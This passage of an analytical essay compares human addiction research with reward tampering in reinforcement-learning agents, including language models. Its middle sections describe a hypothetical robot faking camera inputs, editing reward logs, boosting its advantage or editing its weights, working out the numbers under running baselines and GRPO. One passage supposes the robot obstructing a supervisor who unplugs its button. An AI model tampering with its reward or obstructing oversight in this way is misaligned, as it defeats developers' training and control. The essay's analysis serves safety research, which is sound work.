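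Hogarth attributes addiction to bad moods, pain and withdrawal, which temporarily make the drug seem so much more valuable that it outweighs the person's wish to stay off it. In experiments, people with more severe dependence choose the drug over other rewards more often, and this holds for heroin, cocaine, alcohol and tobacco. People who say they drink or smoke to cope also choose the drug more often. In two studies, putting people in a bad mood made them choose the drug more. Hogarth acknowledges that the evidence from animals is weaker. Stress makes rats seek drugs, but it isn't clear that it does so by making them expect more from the drug.

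He also thinks the evidence for habit in humans is poor. Most studies have not found that drug users form habits more easily than other people. In the minority that have, the drug users may have lost interest in the task and failed to learn which action led to which outcome. Boredom or confusion, rather than habit, might therefore explain why the cocaine-dependent volunteers kept responding for outcomes that had lost their value.

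Other researchers disagree. In a 2024 opinion paper, *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Andreas Heinz and colleagues doubt that compulsion comes from habits taking over. But they also object to Hogarth's strict separation of habit from choice, because the brain areas involved overlap considerably. Ersche (2024) defends the habit account against them in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continue the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*. Pickard discusses a possible compromise, suggested by Nathaniel Daw, in which addicts choose their goal out of habit but pursue it by planning. This would explain how someone can find a dealer in an unfamiliar city without ever having decided that drugs mattered most.

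If Hogarth is right, his evidence supports the shard theorists in part, because the smokers' choices followed the value of tobacco in particular. But it also counts against them, because choosing actions by predicting their outcomes is model-based, and Turner's essay, as now limited, does not cover model-based behavior. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Seth Herd says that people choose this way especially when a decision is important. Still, planning can serve any goal. A smoker may plan to get a cigarette or to feel less anxious, and Hogarth's emphasis on coping suggests that the goal is often to feel less anxious.

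### Three reasons for craving

Pickard distinguishes three kinds of craving by why the person has them. The kinds can overlap, and one person may have different kinds at different times. But whether something else would do instead of the drug depends on the kind of craving.

Cue-induced craving is the kind that Robinson and Berridge's theory explains. A lit pharmacy window can produce a strong desire for pills in someone who sees no reason to take them. Pickard says that in its purest form, this is a desire to take the drug for the sake of taking it. The person doesn't want relief or pleasure, so getting either from another source wouldn't satisfy them. This is very close to what the direct-stimulation reply describes.

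Goal-focused craving is a desire for what the drug does, such as easing pain or giving confidence or a feeling of safety. Pickard says the drug is replaceable in this case if the person can find something else that does the same job. Methadone can replace heroin for someone who mainly wants to avoid withdrawal, and therapy or company may help someone who uses drugs to cope with misery. People with this kind of craving come closest to taking reward by any route, but they still want a particular effect. Someone who drinks to feel less anxious would gain little from a stimulant that raised dopamine but made them more anxious.

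Attachment-based craving comes from a long relationship with the drug. Pickard quotes homeless men who told researchers that heroin was their "old lady" and that they had never cheated on her. For others, being an addict is a large part of who they are. Such people might still miss heroin after finding another source of comfort, as someone who has remarried may miss a former partner. If anything, this is the opposite of valuing reward, since even a perfect substitute for everything the drug does would not satisfy them.

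According to New Books Network, Pickard also argues in her 2026 book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing But Cocaine?*, that some people use drugs to harm themselves, or even to die. She doesn't say how common each kind of craving is, so we can't tell from her account what proportion of addicts would pass or fail the test. Cue-induced and attachment-based craving fit the shard theorists' reply, but goal-focused craving fits it only partly.

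### Do rats want dopamine itself?

It is hard to separate the drug from the dopamine in people. Experimenters can separate them in rats with optogenetics, which gives the rat only the dopamine learning signal.

*Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Millard, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) compared two rates of stimulation in rats. Six rats received one-second bursts at 20 pulses a second, roughly the rate at which dopamine neurons fire during a natural prediction error, though the natural burst is shorter. Five rats received 50 pulses a second, which is faster than natural. All the rats learned that one sound came with stimulation and another with sugar pellets, and that pressing one lever delivered stimulation and pressing another delivered pellets. At first every press worked. Later only one press in five did, on average, and then one in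 ten.

Both groups pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it. When stimulation required more presses, the rats with natural-strength stimulation did not keep up their pressing for it, although they continued to work for pellets. The rats with stronger stimulation worked hard for both. The experimenters then played the sounds while both levers were available but delivered nothing. The pellet sound made both groups press the pellet lever. The stimulation sound made the stronger-stimulation group press the stimulation lever but had no clear effect on the natural-strength group.

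The experimenters tested whether the natural-strength signal was too weak to have any effect. They gave nine other rats a blocking test with two new sounds, and added 20-pulse stimulation to the food that followed one of them. The rats learned more about that sound than about the other. So this stimulation could teach rats that a sound meant food, even though rats would not work hard for the stimulation itself.

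That is close to Turner's distinction, since a signal of natural strength can shape what an animal wants without becoming something the animal wants. But the result with stronger stimulation is harder to square with the shard theorists' view. In the reconstructed reply, extra dopamine makes the acts and cues before it more attractive. Millard and colleagues think the rats sought the experience of the stronger stimulation itself. They suggest that people with addictions may likewise be seeking a specific sensory experience, which would not require the cues or actions to have become valuable.

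Even so, these rats seemed to want the stimulation as one particular thing, alongside sugar, rather than reward from any source. If the sound had given them a general appetite for reward, they should have pressed both levers. They pressed mainly the one for stimulation, as a hungry rat presses for a particular food.

A simpler explanation of the difference between the groups may be that the weaker, natural-strength stimulation was just a small reward, worth one press but not ten. The same rats did repeatedly poke their noses into a hole for it when every poke delivered it. The explanation also fits measurements that Millard and colleagues made of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of three rats. The natural-strength stimulation released less dopamine than a food pellet did, while the stronger stimulation released about as much as a pellet.

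Other experiments also suggest that direct brain stimulation can be a reward. *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement* reports that rats worked for brief stimulation of dopamine neurons even when no sound or light accompanied it, and worked much harder when one did. In *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage*, Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) found that rats spent almost all their time on such stimulation when it was strong and required little work, and less time as it became weaker or required more work. The researchers also concluded that stimulation elsewhere in the brain can be rewarding without acting through dopamine neurons. If so, an animal that wanted reward by any route would not necessarily seek dopamine.

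### People who want the high

Holton and Berridge accept that many addicts get great pleasure from their drugs. Before taking a drug, many of them could say what feeling they want from it, such as the thrill of cocaine or the calm of heroin. They look like reward optimizers by Turner's definition, at least if the feeling counts as reward.

Turner grants that some people value reward for its own sake. He expects intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning to have some values about reward too, but he thinks these will be weaker than their other values, because an agent learns to think about things like trash before it learns to think about reward, so its first values will be about trash. He says he holds this view only weakly. He also points out that someone who thinks about reward while buying pizza is thinking about the shop and the food too, and credit assignment will strengthen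 some of those thoughts as well.

Drugs are a hard case for both points. Someone injecting heroin alone may think about little except how it will feel, so thoughts about the feeling could get much of the credit. Forming first also doesn't seem to protect a value. Most addicts cared about friends, family or work long before they first tried a drug, yet in severe addiction the desire for the drug can outweigh all of these. An agent's desire for reward might likewise come to outweigh its earlier desire for tidy floors.

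Turner's essay raises another reason for doubt. If an agent trains on many different tasks, its maze-solving thoughts may be strengthened only by mazes and its poetry-writing thoughts only by poems, while every task strengthens its thoughts about reward. He again answers that selecting for reward selects equally for the rewarded activities, but that leaves open which of the two kinds of agent training will produce first.

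Part of the reply still holds because "the high" can mean different feelings. One person takes heroin to feel calm, and another takes cocaine for a thrill. Both value an inner state rather than something in the outside world, which is an important concession for a theory on which the robot ends up caring about cans. But each desire is still narrower than wanting whatever makes the reward signal go up.

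### A robot that wants to press the button

If the shard theorists are right about addicts, that is less reassuring about AI than it sounds. Imagine that the trash robot knocks the supervisor's button with its arm early in training. Credit assignment makes the robot more likely to do so again, and after enough presses it has a strong tendency to press the button. The robot doesn't value reward, but it has stopped picking up trash, just as it would have if it did value reward.

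If the supervisor unplugs the button, a robot that values reward will look for another way to get it, while one that presses out of habit will keep pressing until training weakens the habit. But a robot that wants the button and can plan, as Hogarth thinks addicts plan to get drugs, may try to get the button plugged back in and stop the supervisor from unplugging it again. Holton and Berridge make a similar point about William James's alcoholic, who said he would run past a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Real addicts, they say, would go around or wait for a lull. A robot could be just as resourceful in pursuing its button without caring about reward in general.

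The reply does affect when we should expect tampering to start. A robot that values reward may tamper as soon as it discovers that it can. A robot that resembles the first-time cocaine smoker has no desire to press the button until it has pressed it and training has reinforced the press. Keeping the button out of this robot's reach during training would prevent the desire from forming, and once the desire has formed, blocking the one route the robot knows might be enough to stop it. This protection would be weaker if the robot generalised from its own button to other ways of producing the same number, much as some people who start with one drug go on to use several.

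## Which kind of tampering would act on an AI as a drug acts on a brain?

In Redish's model of addiction, a drug adds to the prediction error after the brain has subtracted the reward it expected. In most reward tampering, the agent fakes the reward before this step, so the training program subtracts an expectation from the fake reward just as it would from a real one. An agent can learn to tamper very quickly this way, but the learning stops once tampering is routine. To imitate the drug, an agent would have to change the advantage, which is what remains after the subtraction. An agent in training usually has no access to the advantage, and one that wanted only reward would gain nothing by changing it.

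### From the bin to the weights

Suppose a program called the reward function replaces the trash robot's supervisor. It receives pictures from a camera above the bin and outputs a reward of 1 whenever they show trash landing in the bin. A log records the reward. A separate training program reads the log, subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, and uses the advantage to change the robot's weights. The robot could interfere at any of these points.

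| Point of interference | What the robot does | Class in Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the reward function | Plays the camera a video of falling trash | Input tampering |
| Reward function | Rewrites the program to give 10 for anything | Reward-function tampering |
| Recorded reward | Changes a number in the log to 10 | Reward-function tampering |
| Baseline | Stops the baseline from rising | None |
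| Advantage | Adds 2 after the training program has subtracted the baseline | None |
| Weights | Edits its own network | None |

When an agent tampers with the inputs to its reward function, the function still works correctly, but on false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also count virtual reality headsets as input tampering, which people use partly to fool their own reward circuits. Saccharin might be another example, since it activates a rat's circuits for detecting sweetness without supplying any sugar. Input tampering can interfere with an agent's other tasks if they depend on the same sensors. For example, a robot that covered its only camera with a picture of a full bin would bump into furniture.

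Reward-function tampering includes changing the program that computes the reward, changing the number it produces, and feedback tampering, in which the agent influences how people train or correct the reward function. Language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks have rewritten their own reward functions, though less than one per cent of the time, according to the review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

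An agent that has tampered with its reward function may still have to work for its reward. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks alone, but it can also step on squares that switch the reward for diamonds or for rocks between +1 and −1. It earns the most reward by setting both to +1 and then collecting both diamonds and rocks.

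Everitt and colleagues list pleasure-giving drugs and electrodes in the brain under reward-function tampering, because they take both to increase pleasure or reward directly. This fits heroin fairly well, since activity at mu-opioid receptors signals pleasure. But if dopamine carries the prediction error, cocaine acts later, at the point that corresponds to the advantage, and neither of their classes covers it. (A prediction error and an advantage are different quantities, but both compare an outcome with an expectation, and many algorithms calculate the advantage from prediction errors.)

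### Faking the reward

If an agent learns by policy gradients, it makes little difference whether the agent fools the camera, rewrites the program or edits the log, because in each case the training program receives a false number and uses it as the reward.

Suppose the baseline is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) used a running average to train models whose reward was the grade they gave their own answers. The robot has binned trash for so long that the baseline is 1. Then it happens to edit the log, changing its reward to 10. The advantage is 9, far larger than any in its earlier training, so the update makes editing the log much more likely.

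If the robot edits the log on every attempt from then on, the baseline rises to 1.9 and then 2.71, and the advantage falls to 8.1 and then 7.29. The advantage is below 1 by the 22nd edit and about 0.05 by the 50th. The sum of the advantages never exceeds 90, however many edits the robot makes.

By then the robot edits the log nearly every time, although training barely reinforces this any more. If it bins some trash without editing the log, it gets a reward of 1 against a baseline of almost 10, and the advantage of about −9 makes it even less likely to do so again.

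A learner with value estimates ends up in the same position. The estimate for "about to edit the log" rises to 10, and then the prediction error disappears. Africa and Ting prove that if faking always gives the maximum reward of 1, and honest work always earns less than some limit below 1 on average, then the best policy is to fake at every step. Even so, faking forever has a finite value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. A drug's value has no such ceiling in Redish's model, so a faked reward affects learning as a large honest reward would, and not yet as Redish's drug does.

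The exception is a robot that can choose what number to write. Once the baseline has reached 10, writing 10 again gives an advantage of 0, but writing 11 gives an advantage of 1. Training therefore favours larger and larger numbers. If the robot started at 10 and wrote 0.9 more each time, its advantage would stay at 9, much as an addict might raise the dose to keep getting the same effect. Many training set-ups prevent this by limiting the reward. In Africa and Ting's experiments, for example, no grade could exceed 1.

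Tampering can also be permanent, in which case the agent may not need to repeat it. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a demonstration in which an agent could visit a square that altered its sensors, so that every later observation came with the largest reward the software allowed. After the agent went there, it no longer favored useful actions, because every action gave the same reward. If a robot in training did this, the baseline would rise to the new reward level and the advantage of every action would fall to zero. An addict, however, has to keep taking a drug because it wears off, and each dose gives the brain another chance to reinforce taking it.

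### Adding to the advantage

Now suppose the robot leaves the log alone and finds a switch that adds 2 to its advantage. Pressing the switch earns no reward. The first time the robot presses it instead of binning trash, the recorded reward is 0 and the baseline is 1, so the advantage is 0 − 1 + 2 = 1. As the robot keeps pressing, the baseline falls towards 0 and the advantage rises towards 2. After fifty presses, the advantages add up to about 90, which is the most that the fake reward of 10 could ever contribute. Every later press adds about 2 more.

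This is much closer to Redish's drug, but it lacks the floor in his formula. If the switch added only 0.5, the robot would go back to binning trash for a reward of 1. Under Redish's formula, even a small surge keeps raising the drug's value.

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* had already applied a model of addiction in natural agents to wireheading in 2018. The comparison depends on whether the drug-like effect in such a model comes before or after the learner subtracts the reward it expected.

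Each press changes the weights less as the robot becomes more certain to press. The policy-gradient formula multiplies the advantage by ∇θ log π(a|s), and for a simple policy with two actions and one weight, this factor is 1 − π(a|s). When the probability of pressing is 0.99, each press changes the weight a fiftieth as much as when it was 0.5. But the odds of pressing keep growing, roughly in proportion to the number of presses. The robot's behaviour may look the same after a thousand presses as after a hundred, but it will be harder to change.

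The two kinds of tampering also differ in what happens when they stop working. If someone locks the log, a failed edit earns a reward of 0 against a baseline of 10, so the updates immediately start to make editing less likely. If someone disconnects the switch, a press earns 0 against a baseline that is also about 0, so the advantage is about 0 and nothing discourages pressing. The robot will learn to bin trash again only if it happens to bin some, and the longer it has been pressing the switch, the less likely that is.

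The extra advantage has to depend on what the robot does. If the robot added 2 to the advantage of every action, each action would get stronger whenever it occurred, but on average these changes would cancel, as they did for the useless beep. The addition also has to come late enough, because many training programs subtract the average advantage in a batch of attempts from each advantage before updating the weights. If the robot pressed the switch in every attempt and the 2 was added before this step, the subtraction would remove it.

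Interfering with the baseline mostly fails for the same reason. A baseline that is too low adds the same amount to every advantage. *CoRPO* (2025) describes how this happens by accident when a training program estimates the baseline from a few attempts. About half the time the estimate is too low, and a mediocre attempt can then get a positive advantage. A robot that held its baseline down would make its training less stable without giving itself a lasting preference for tampering. But if it held the baseline at 1 and also kept writing 10 in the log, every edit would have an advantage of 9, so the two kinds of interference together would act like the switch.

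An agent that wanted as much reward as possible would have a motive to edit the log but none to press the switch, since pressing brings no reward and takes time away from work that does. The robot can come to press the switch only because training reinforces pressing it. This fits the shard theorists' claim that drugs act on reinforcement without supplying what normally triggers it. The tampering that most resembles a drug is therefore different from the kind Everitt and colleagues analyse, which raises the reward an agent observes.

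Developers would see the difference in the average reward, which rises sharply when a robot edits its log and falls when it spends its time on the switch. They are also less likely to encounter the switch in practice. An agent in training may be able to change a test or the files it reads, but the advantage usually exists only in the training program's memory, often on another machine.

### When training compares a group of attempts

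Many developers train language models without a running baseline. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards vary.

Suppose one of n attempts tampers and gets a reward that is d higher than the others, which all tie. The average rises by d/n, so the tampering attempt lies d(n − 1)/n above it. The standard deviation is d√(n − 1)/n. Dividing the first quantity by the second leaves an advantage of

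√(n − 1)

which doesn't depend on d. In a group of eight the advantage is about 2.65, whether the fake reward is 10 or 10 million. (Some programs calculate the standard deviation with n − 1 where this calculation uses n, which gives 2.47, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found.) With only two attempts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division removes everything except which reward was larger.

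*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derive the general case in which rewards take only two values. If k of the n attempts get the higher reward, each of those has an advantage of √((n − k)/k), and each of the others has −√(k/(n − k)). For a group of eight this gives:

| Attempts that tamper | Advantage of each tampering attempt | Advantage of each honest attempt |
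|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | No honest attempts |

When all eight attempts tamper and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When seven tamper, the one honest attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) finds a similar pattern in ordinary training, where a model's few failures get increasingly negative advantages as it comes to answer nearly every question correctly. So group normalization, like the running baseline, reinforces tampering until it takes over the policy, and then the reinforcement stops. But if the model could add 2 to the advantage after the division, each attempt would keep the extra 2 even when all eight added it.

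The size of the fake reward can't raise the tampering attempt's own advantage, but it does change the advantages of the other attempts. Suppose four of seven honest attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other three fail and earn 0. In a group of just those seven, each success would have an advantage of 0.87 and each failure −1.15. If the group includes an eighth attempt with a fake reward of 1,000, those advantages become −0.377 and −0.380. The training program then discourages success nearly as strongly as failure, and the model learns almost nothing about the task from that group.

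Group normalization also doesn't stop the fake rewards from growing. If all eight attempts tamper but seven write 10 and one writes 11, the one that writes 11 gets an advantage of 2.65. It would get the same advantage by writing 10.1, because multiplying all the differences in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged, as Li and colleagues show. If the reward has no upper limit and the model can choose the number, training could keep pushing it to write larger ones.

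Some remedies for other problems would change these results. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) works out what happens when a training program adds artificial attempts with a reward of 0 to a group in which every attempt succeeded, so that the AI can still learn something from the group. But if all eight attempts had succeeded by tampering, adding one artificial attempt would give each of them an advantage of about a third, and training would start to reinforce tampering again.

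Other developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. For one success among eight attempts with rewards of 0 and 1, this makes the advantage about a third as large, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. But without the division, the advantage again depends on the size of the fake reward. A fake 10 among seven honest rewards of 1 would have an advantage of 7.9 instead of 2.65.

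### Edited weights and frozen weights

An agent that could edit its own weights would not need reward to change its behaviour. With a single edit, the robot could make itself certain to press the switch. Something a little like this may happen in people if Robinson and Berridge are right that repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive without any new learning. On their theory, part of a drug's effect is more like a change to the weights than an addition to the advantage.

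Whether an agent would choose to edit itself depends on how it judges the result. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a proof by Everitt and others that self-modification is harmless for agents that judge possible futures by their current values.

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it. Suppose the trash robot's manufacturer does this, and the robot then discovers in a customer's kitchen that it can edit the log. Editing the log raises the number to 10, but no training program uses that number to update the weights. The next time the robot is in exactly the same situation, it will be no more likely to edit the log than before, so it can't become addicted by tampering.

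The robot may tamper even if its weights are frozen. If training has already made it value the score, editing the log gets it what it values from the first day. It would then be more like someone who already wants money and finds an unlocked till than like an addict. Freezing the weights prevents tampering from creating new desires, but it also preserves any that formed earlier.

Some networks can also learn in a limited way while their weights are frozen. For example, if a network receives its recent rewards as input and the better of two actions changed often during training, it can learn to switch actions after a few failures. A language model that can see its past scores might likewise tamper more often after tampering has worked once. Clearing the scores from its input would undo this change. But if the developers later train a new version on records of the old one's actions and scores,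 the tampering could still affect the new version's weights.

### Tolerance, withdrawal and need

A person who develops tolerance gets less effect from the same dose. Faked reward is partly similar, because a fake 10 has less effect as the baseline rises. But the robot's baseline would rise in the same way with honest rewards, whereas tolerance in the body involves changes that the drug itself causes. Nothing in ordinary training would turn the switch's 2 into a 1. These differences don't undermine the comparison with Redish's drug, which is addictive in his model with or without tolerance.

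Withdrawal has a weaker counterpart in the robot. If someone locks the log and the robot goes back to earning 1 for each can, its advantages will be strongly negative at first, and the baseline will take about twenty attempts to fall from 10 to 2. Honest work will earn less than the baseline during that time. But the robot has no fever or aches that tampering would relieve, and a robot with frozen weights has no baseline. The comparison doesn't depend on withdrawal, because people sometimes have withdrawal or craving without the other, as Pickard's hospital patients did.

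The update also works the same way whether or not the robot feels anything. Although this doesn't affect the comparison with Redish's model, which doesn't include pleasure either, it matters a lot when comparing the robot to people who take heroin for the high, because the robot may not feel one.

AI systems have no bodily needs, but designers can give them simulated ones. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in a simple video game three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need was a number between 0 and 1 that grew over time until the agent acted to relieve it. The agent's drive was the sum of the squares of these three numbers. At each step, the agent received extra reward equal to the fall in its drive, or lost reward if the drive rose. Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to 0, which Metoyer classes as tampering with the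 inputs to the reward function.

Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75, and resetting the needs immediately gave the agent a reward of 0.75. After that, another reset could only recover what the agent had lost in the meantime. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and the agent does nothing else to relieve them, each reaches 0.25 after forty steps. The drive is then 0.19, so the agent has lost 0.19 of reward and can regain that amount by resetting. Because these gains and losses cancel, the agent can never collect more than 0.75 of this extra reward in total. Most agents with the reset action still failed to learn the game, although solving it would have given them more reward.

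Resetting a need resembles taking a drug to feel normal again more closely than editing a log does. But an opioid user's body adapts to the drug, so each dose helps create the need for the next. The needs of Metoyer's agents grow at the same rate however often the agents reset them. A designer could make each reset speed up that growth, though most reward-tampering agents would have no needs at all.

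Whether that spoils the comparison depends on what causes addiction in people. In Redish's model, a surge in the learning signal is enough to cause addiction, so an agent that could add to its own advantage would have the essential part of it. If Hogarth is right that addiction comes mainly from pain, low mood and withdrawal, the robot with the switch lacks the main cause, even though the switch affects its learning much as Redish thinks cocaine affects the brain's learning.

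## Why do most people avoid addictive drugs?

According to the foresight argument, most people avoid heroin because they can predict how it would change what they value. Surveys confirm that very few people take heroin, but not that foresight is the reason. People have other reasons to fear heroin, and many use nicotine, which makes a larger share of its users dependent than cocaine does. It can even make sense to take a drug despite foreseeing addiction.

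### How many people take heroin or cocaine?

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US government agency, surveys drug use across the country every year. In its latest results, *2025 NSDUH Detailed Tables* (2026), it estimates that 2.4 per cent of adults had ever tried heroin and 15.4 per cent had ever tried cocaine.

The true figure for heroin is probably higher. The survey leaves out people in jail and homeless people outside shelters (SAMHSA, 2026), and heroin use is probably more common in both groups. But even if the true figure were three times as high, more than nine in ten adults would never have tried heroin.

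Most people who have tried heroin or cocaine are not taking it now. Of the 6.4 million adults who had ever used heroin, about 580,000, or 9 per cent, had used it in the past year. For cocaine the share was 12 per cent. Some former heroin users may have moved to illegally made fentanyl, a stronger opioid that SAMHSA counts separately. In the past year, 734,000 adults had used it.

### How many users become dependent?

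*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2010) used a national US survey to estimate how many users of four drugs become dependent. The table gives these estimates, which Drug Policy Facts quotes. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Drug | Dependent within ten years of first use | Dependent at some time in life | Dependent later, among those not dependent after ten years |
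|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 61% |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13% |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 7% |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 3% |

The study did not cover heroin. Cougle (2021) notes that other estimates also tend to put nicotine first and cannabis last. Dependence is more likely among people with low incomes, little education or a psychiatric disorder.

About four in five cocaine users never become dependent, so it would be wrong to predict that cocaine will change most users' values as drastically as Udell expects heroin to. Someone who avoids cocaine to protect their values is therefore avoiding a risk, and how large a risk they will accept depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

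Suppose a drug offers a benefit b but has a probability p of causing dependence, which would do harm L. Someone who weighs only these things will refuse the drug if pL is greater than b. For cocaine, p is 0.209, so they will refuse if the harm of dependence is more than about 4.8 times the benefit. For nicotine, p is 0.675, so they will refuse if the harm is more than about 1.5 times the benefit. So if dependence were equally bad whatever the drug, people should be much warier of nicotine than of cocaine.

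People probably think dependence on nicotine is less bad than dependence on heroin. A smoker can usually keep a job and a family, while someone addicted to heroin may lose both. This supports a narrower version of the shard theorists' explanation, in which people don't mind acquiring a new desire as long as it leaves room for the old ones. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that people are afraid of losing their job and family.

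### What can surveys tell us about people's reasons?

Someone might refuse heroin because they fear becoming a person who cares about little else. They might also fear illness, death, arrest or what their friends would think. Others can't afford heroin, don't know where to buy it or have never been interested.

Most of these reasons would also apply to someone who valued only reward. Death would end that person's reward, and prison or poverty would probably reduce it, so they would avoid a drug likely to lead to any of these. Refusing heroin for fear of an overdose or arrest therefore isn't evidence that people are protecting their values.

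SAMHSA has asked people in its survey how much they risk harming themselves, physically and in other ways, if they use various drugs. Someone who fears an overdose and someone who fears losing interest in their children can both answer "great risk", so the answers don't show which kind of harm people fear. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, SAMHSA asks only adolescents about risk from 2025, so the 2024 figures are the latest for adults.

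The table compares SAMHSA figures on risk and access with the share of adults who had by SAMHSA's estimate ever used each drug.

| Drug | Adults who saw great risk in using it | Adults who thought it fairly or very easy to get | Adults who had ever used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | 83.5% (once or twice) | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| LSD | 57.7% (once or twice) | 13.7% | 11.7% |
| Cocaine | 66.5% (once a month) | 20.6% | 16.1% |
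| Marijuana | 20.8% (once a month) | 69.7% | 51.0% |

Adults thought heroin and LSD were about equally easy to get, but nearly five times as many had tried LSD as heroin. The lifetime figures partly reflect how easy the drugs were to get decades ago, but LSD also had nearly three times as many users as heroin in the past year, so access doesn't seem to explain the difference. People may fear heroin more, or they may just find LSD more interesting.

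More than half of adults saw great risk in trying LSD once or twice, although LSD rarely causes addiction, so they were probably thinking of some other harm. Many of the people who saw great risk in heroin may also have been thinking of harms other than addiction.

The survey does show that many people avoid drugs they think they could easily get. About 34.7 million adults thought heroin would be easy to get, but only 546,000 had used it in the past year. Even if all the users were among the 34.7 million, more than 98 per cent of the adults who thought they could easily get heroin had not used it in that year. For cocaine, the figure is about 92 per cent.

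Some people also avoid heroin without thinking it very dangerous. In 2024, 16.5 per cent of adults did not see great risk in trying it once or twice, but only 2.5 per cent had ever done so. At least 14 per cent of adults had therefore never tried heroin despite seeing no great risk in it, though many of them may have seen a moderate risk. Among people aged 12 to 17, about 45 per cent did not see great risk, and only 0.1 per cent had tried heroin. Lack of access may matter more at that age, since fewer than 5 per cent thought heroin would be easy to get.

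Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of people aged 18 to 25 who had ever used cocaine fell from 7.9 to 6.4 per cent. Over the same period, the share who saw great risk in using it monthly rose from 57.6 to 59.8 per cent, and the share who thought it easy to get fell from 21.2 to 19.5 per cent. Either change could have reduced cocaine use, and the survey doesn't show which one did.

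Legal drugs give some idea of what people do when they have less to fear from the police or their friends. In 2025, 87.2 per cent of adults had used nicotine or alcohol at some time. About 18 per cent had used nicotine but none of the illicit drugs on SAMHSA's list, which includes marijuana. These people had taken the drug most likely to make them dependent and avoided less addictive ones. This suggests that foresight about dependence often does not determine whether people avoid a drug, although many of these people may have started smoking before they understood the risk.

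A survey could separate the reasons better by asking about an imaginary drug. The drug would be legal, free and physically harmless, and no one would think less of you for taking it, but after a few doses you would want it more than anything else. Someone who still refused would be doing so because the drug would change their values.

### Refusing a drug without foresight

Most of the rats in Ahmed's and Venniro's experiments also turned down drugs, choosing sweetened water or company instead. A rat almost certainly can't predict that cocaine will change what it wants. It just prefers the alternative available at the time.

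These rats had already taken the drug, so they resemble people who try a drug and stop more than people who never try it. Like the rats, many people who try cocaine may stop because they have other things they would rather do. Circumstances matter for people too. According to New Books Network, Pickard's 2026 book treats social, cultural and economic circumstances as crucial to explaining addiction.

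Whatever stops people from ever trying heroin must act before the first dose. This could be foresight, but it could also be upbringing. If a child's parents react with alarm whenever anyone mentions heroin, the child may learn to avoid the drug long before understanding what addiction is. In shard theory's terms, past reinforcement has formed a shard against heroin, and as an adult this person may refuse it without predicting the consequences. So shard theorists don't need the foresight argument to explain why most people avoid heroin.

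The two explanations lead to different predictions when the drug is unfamiliar. A person who has only learned to fear heroin may not recognise a new opioid as dangerous, especially if a doctor prescribes it. A person with foresight would ask what the new drug does to people and could refuse it based on the answer.

### How well can people predict craving?

To protect your values from a drug, you need some idea of what the drug would do to them. This is difficult because you usually make the prediction while calm, and calm people have difficulty predicting how they will choose when they are hungry, angry or craving a drug. Psychologists call this the "hot-cold empathy gap".

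Pickard describes cocaine users who put drugs above food and sex only when they imagine being under the influence, which shows how much a person's state can affect their preferences. Their general ranking would be a poor predictor of what they would choose after a first dose. But the reversal also shows that people who know a drug well can partly imagine how it will affect their preferences. Someone who has never taken it has much less information for imagining this.

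Early experience with a drug can be misleading too. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimate that about 84 per cent of nicotine users are not dependent ten years after they start. A smoker in this group might reasonably conclude that they can smoke without becoming dependent, but about 61 per cent of the group become dependent later. Cocaine users who are not dependent after ten years are much less likely to become dependent later.

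If people underestimate future craving, they will be more willing to try a drug, so this mistake can't explain why they refuse heroin, but overestimating the danger could. For example, a person who wrongly believed that one dose of LSD would destroy their personality might refuse it to protect their values. Their reasoning would fit the foresight argument, although their prediction was false. So even if most people refuse heroin to protect their values, this doesn't show that they can accurately predict how experiences will change them.

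### Taking a drug with full foresight

In the economic theory of rational addiction, associated with Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, a person can foresee a drug's effects and still choose to take it.

Suppose a month without the drug is worth s to someone who has never taken it. A month on the drug is worth 9 for the first six months and 5 from then on. Once the person has started, a month without the drug is worth only s − 2, because they miss it. They know all of this in advance. They discount later months by a factor γ, as in the trash robot's formula. If they expect to continue once they have started, taking the drug is better than never starting when

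9(1 − γ⁶) + 5γ⁶ > s

The left side is the average monthly value of life with the drug, with later months counting for less.

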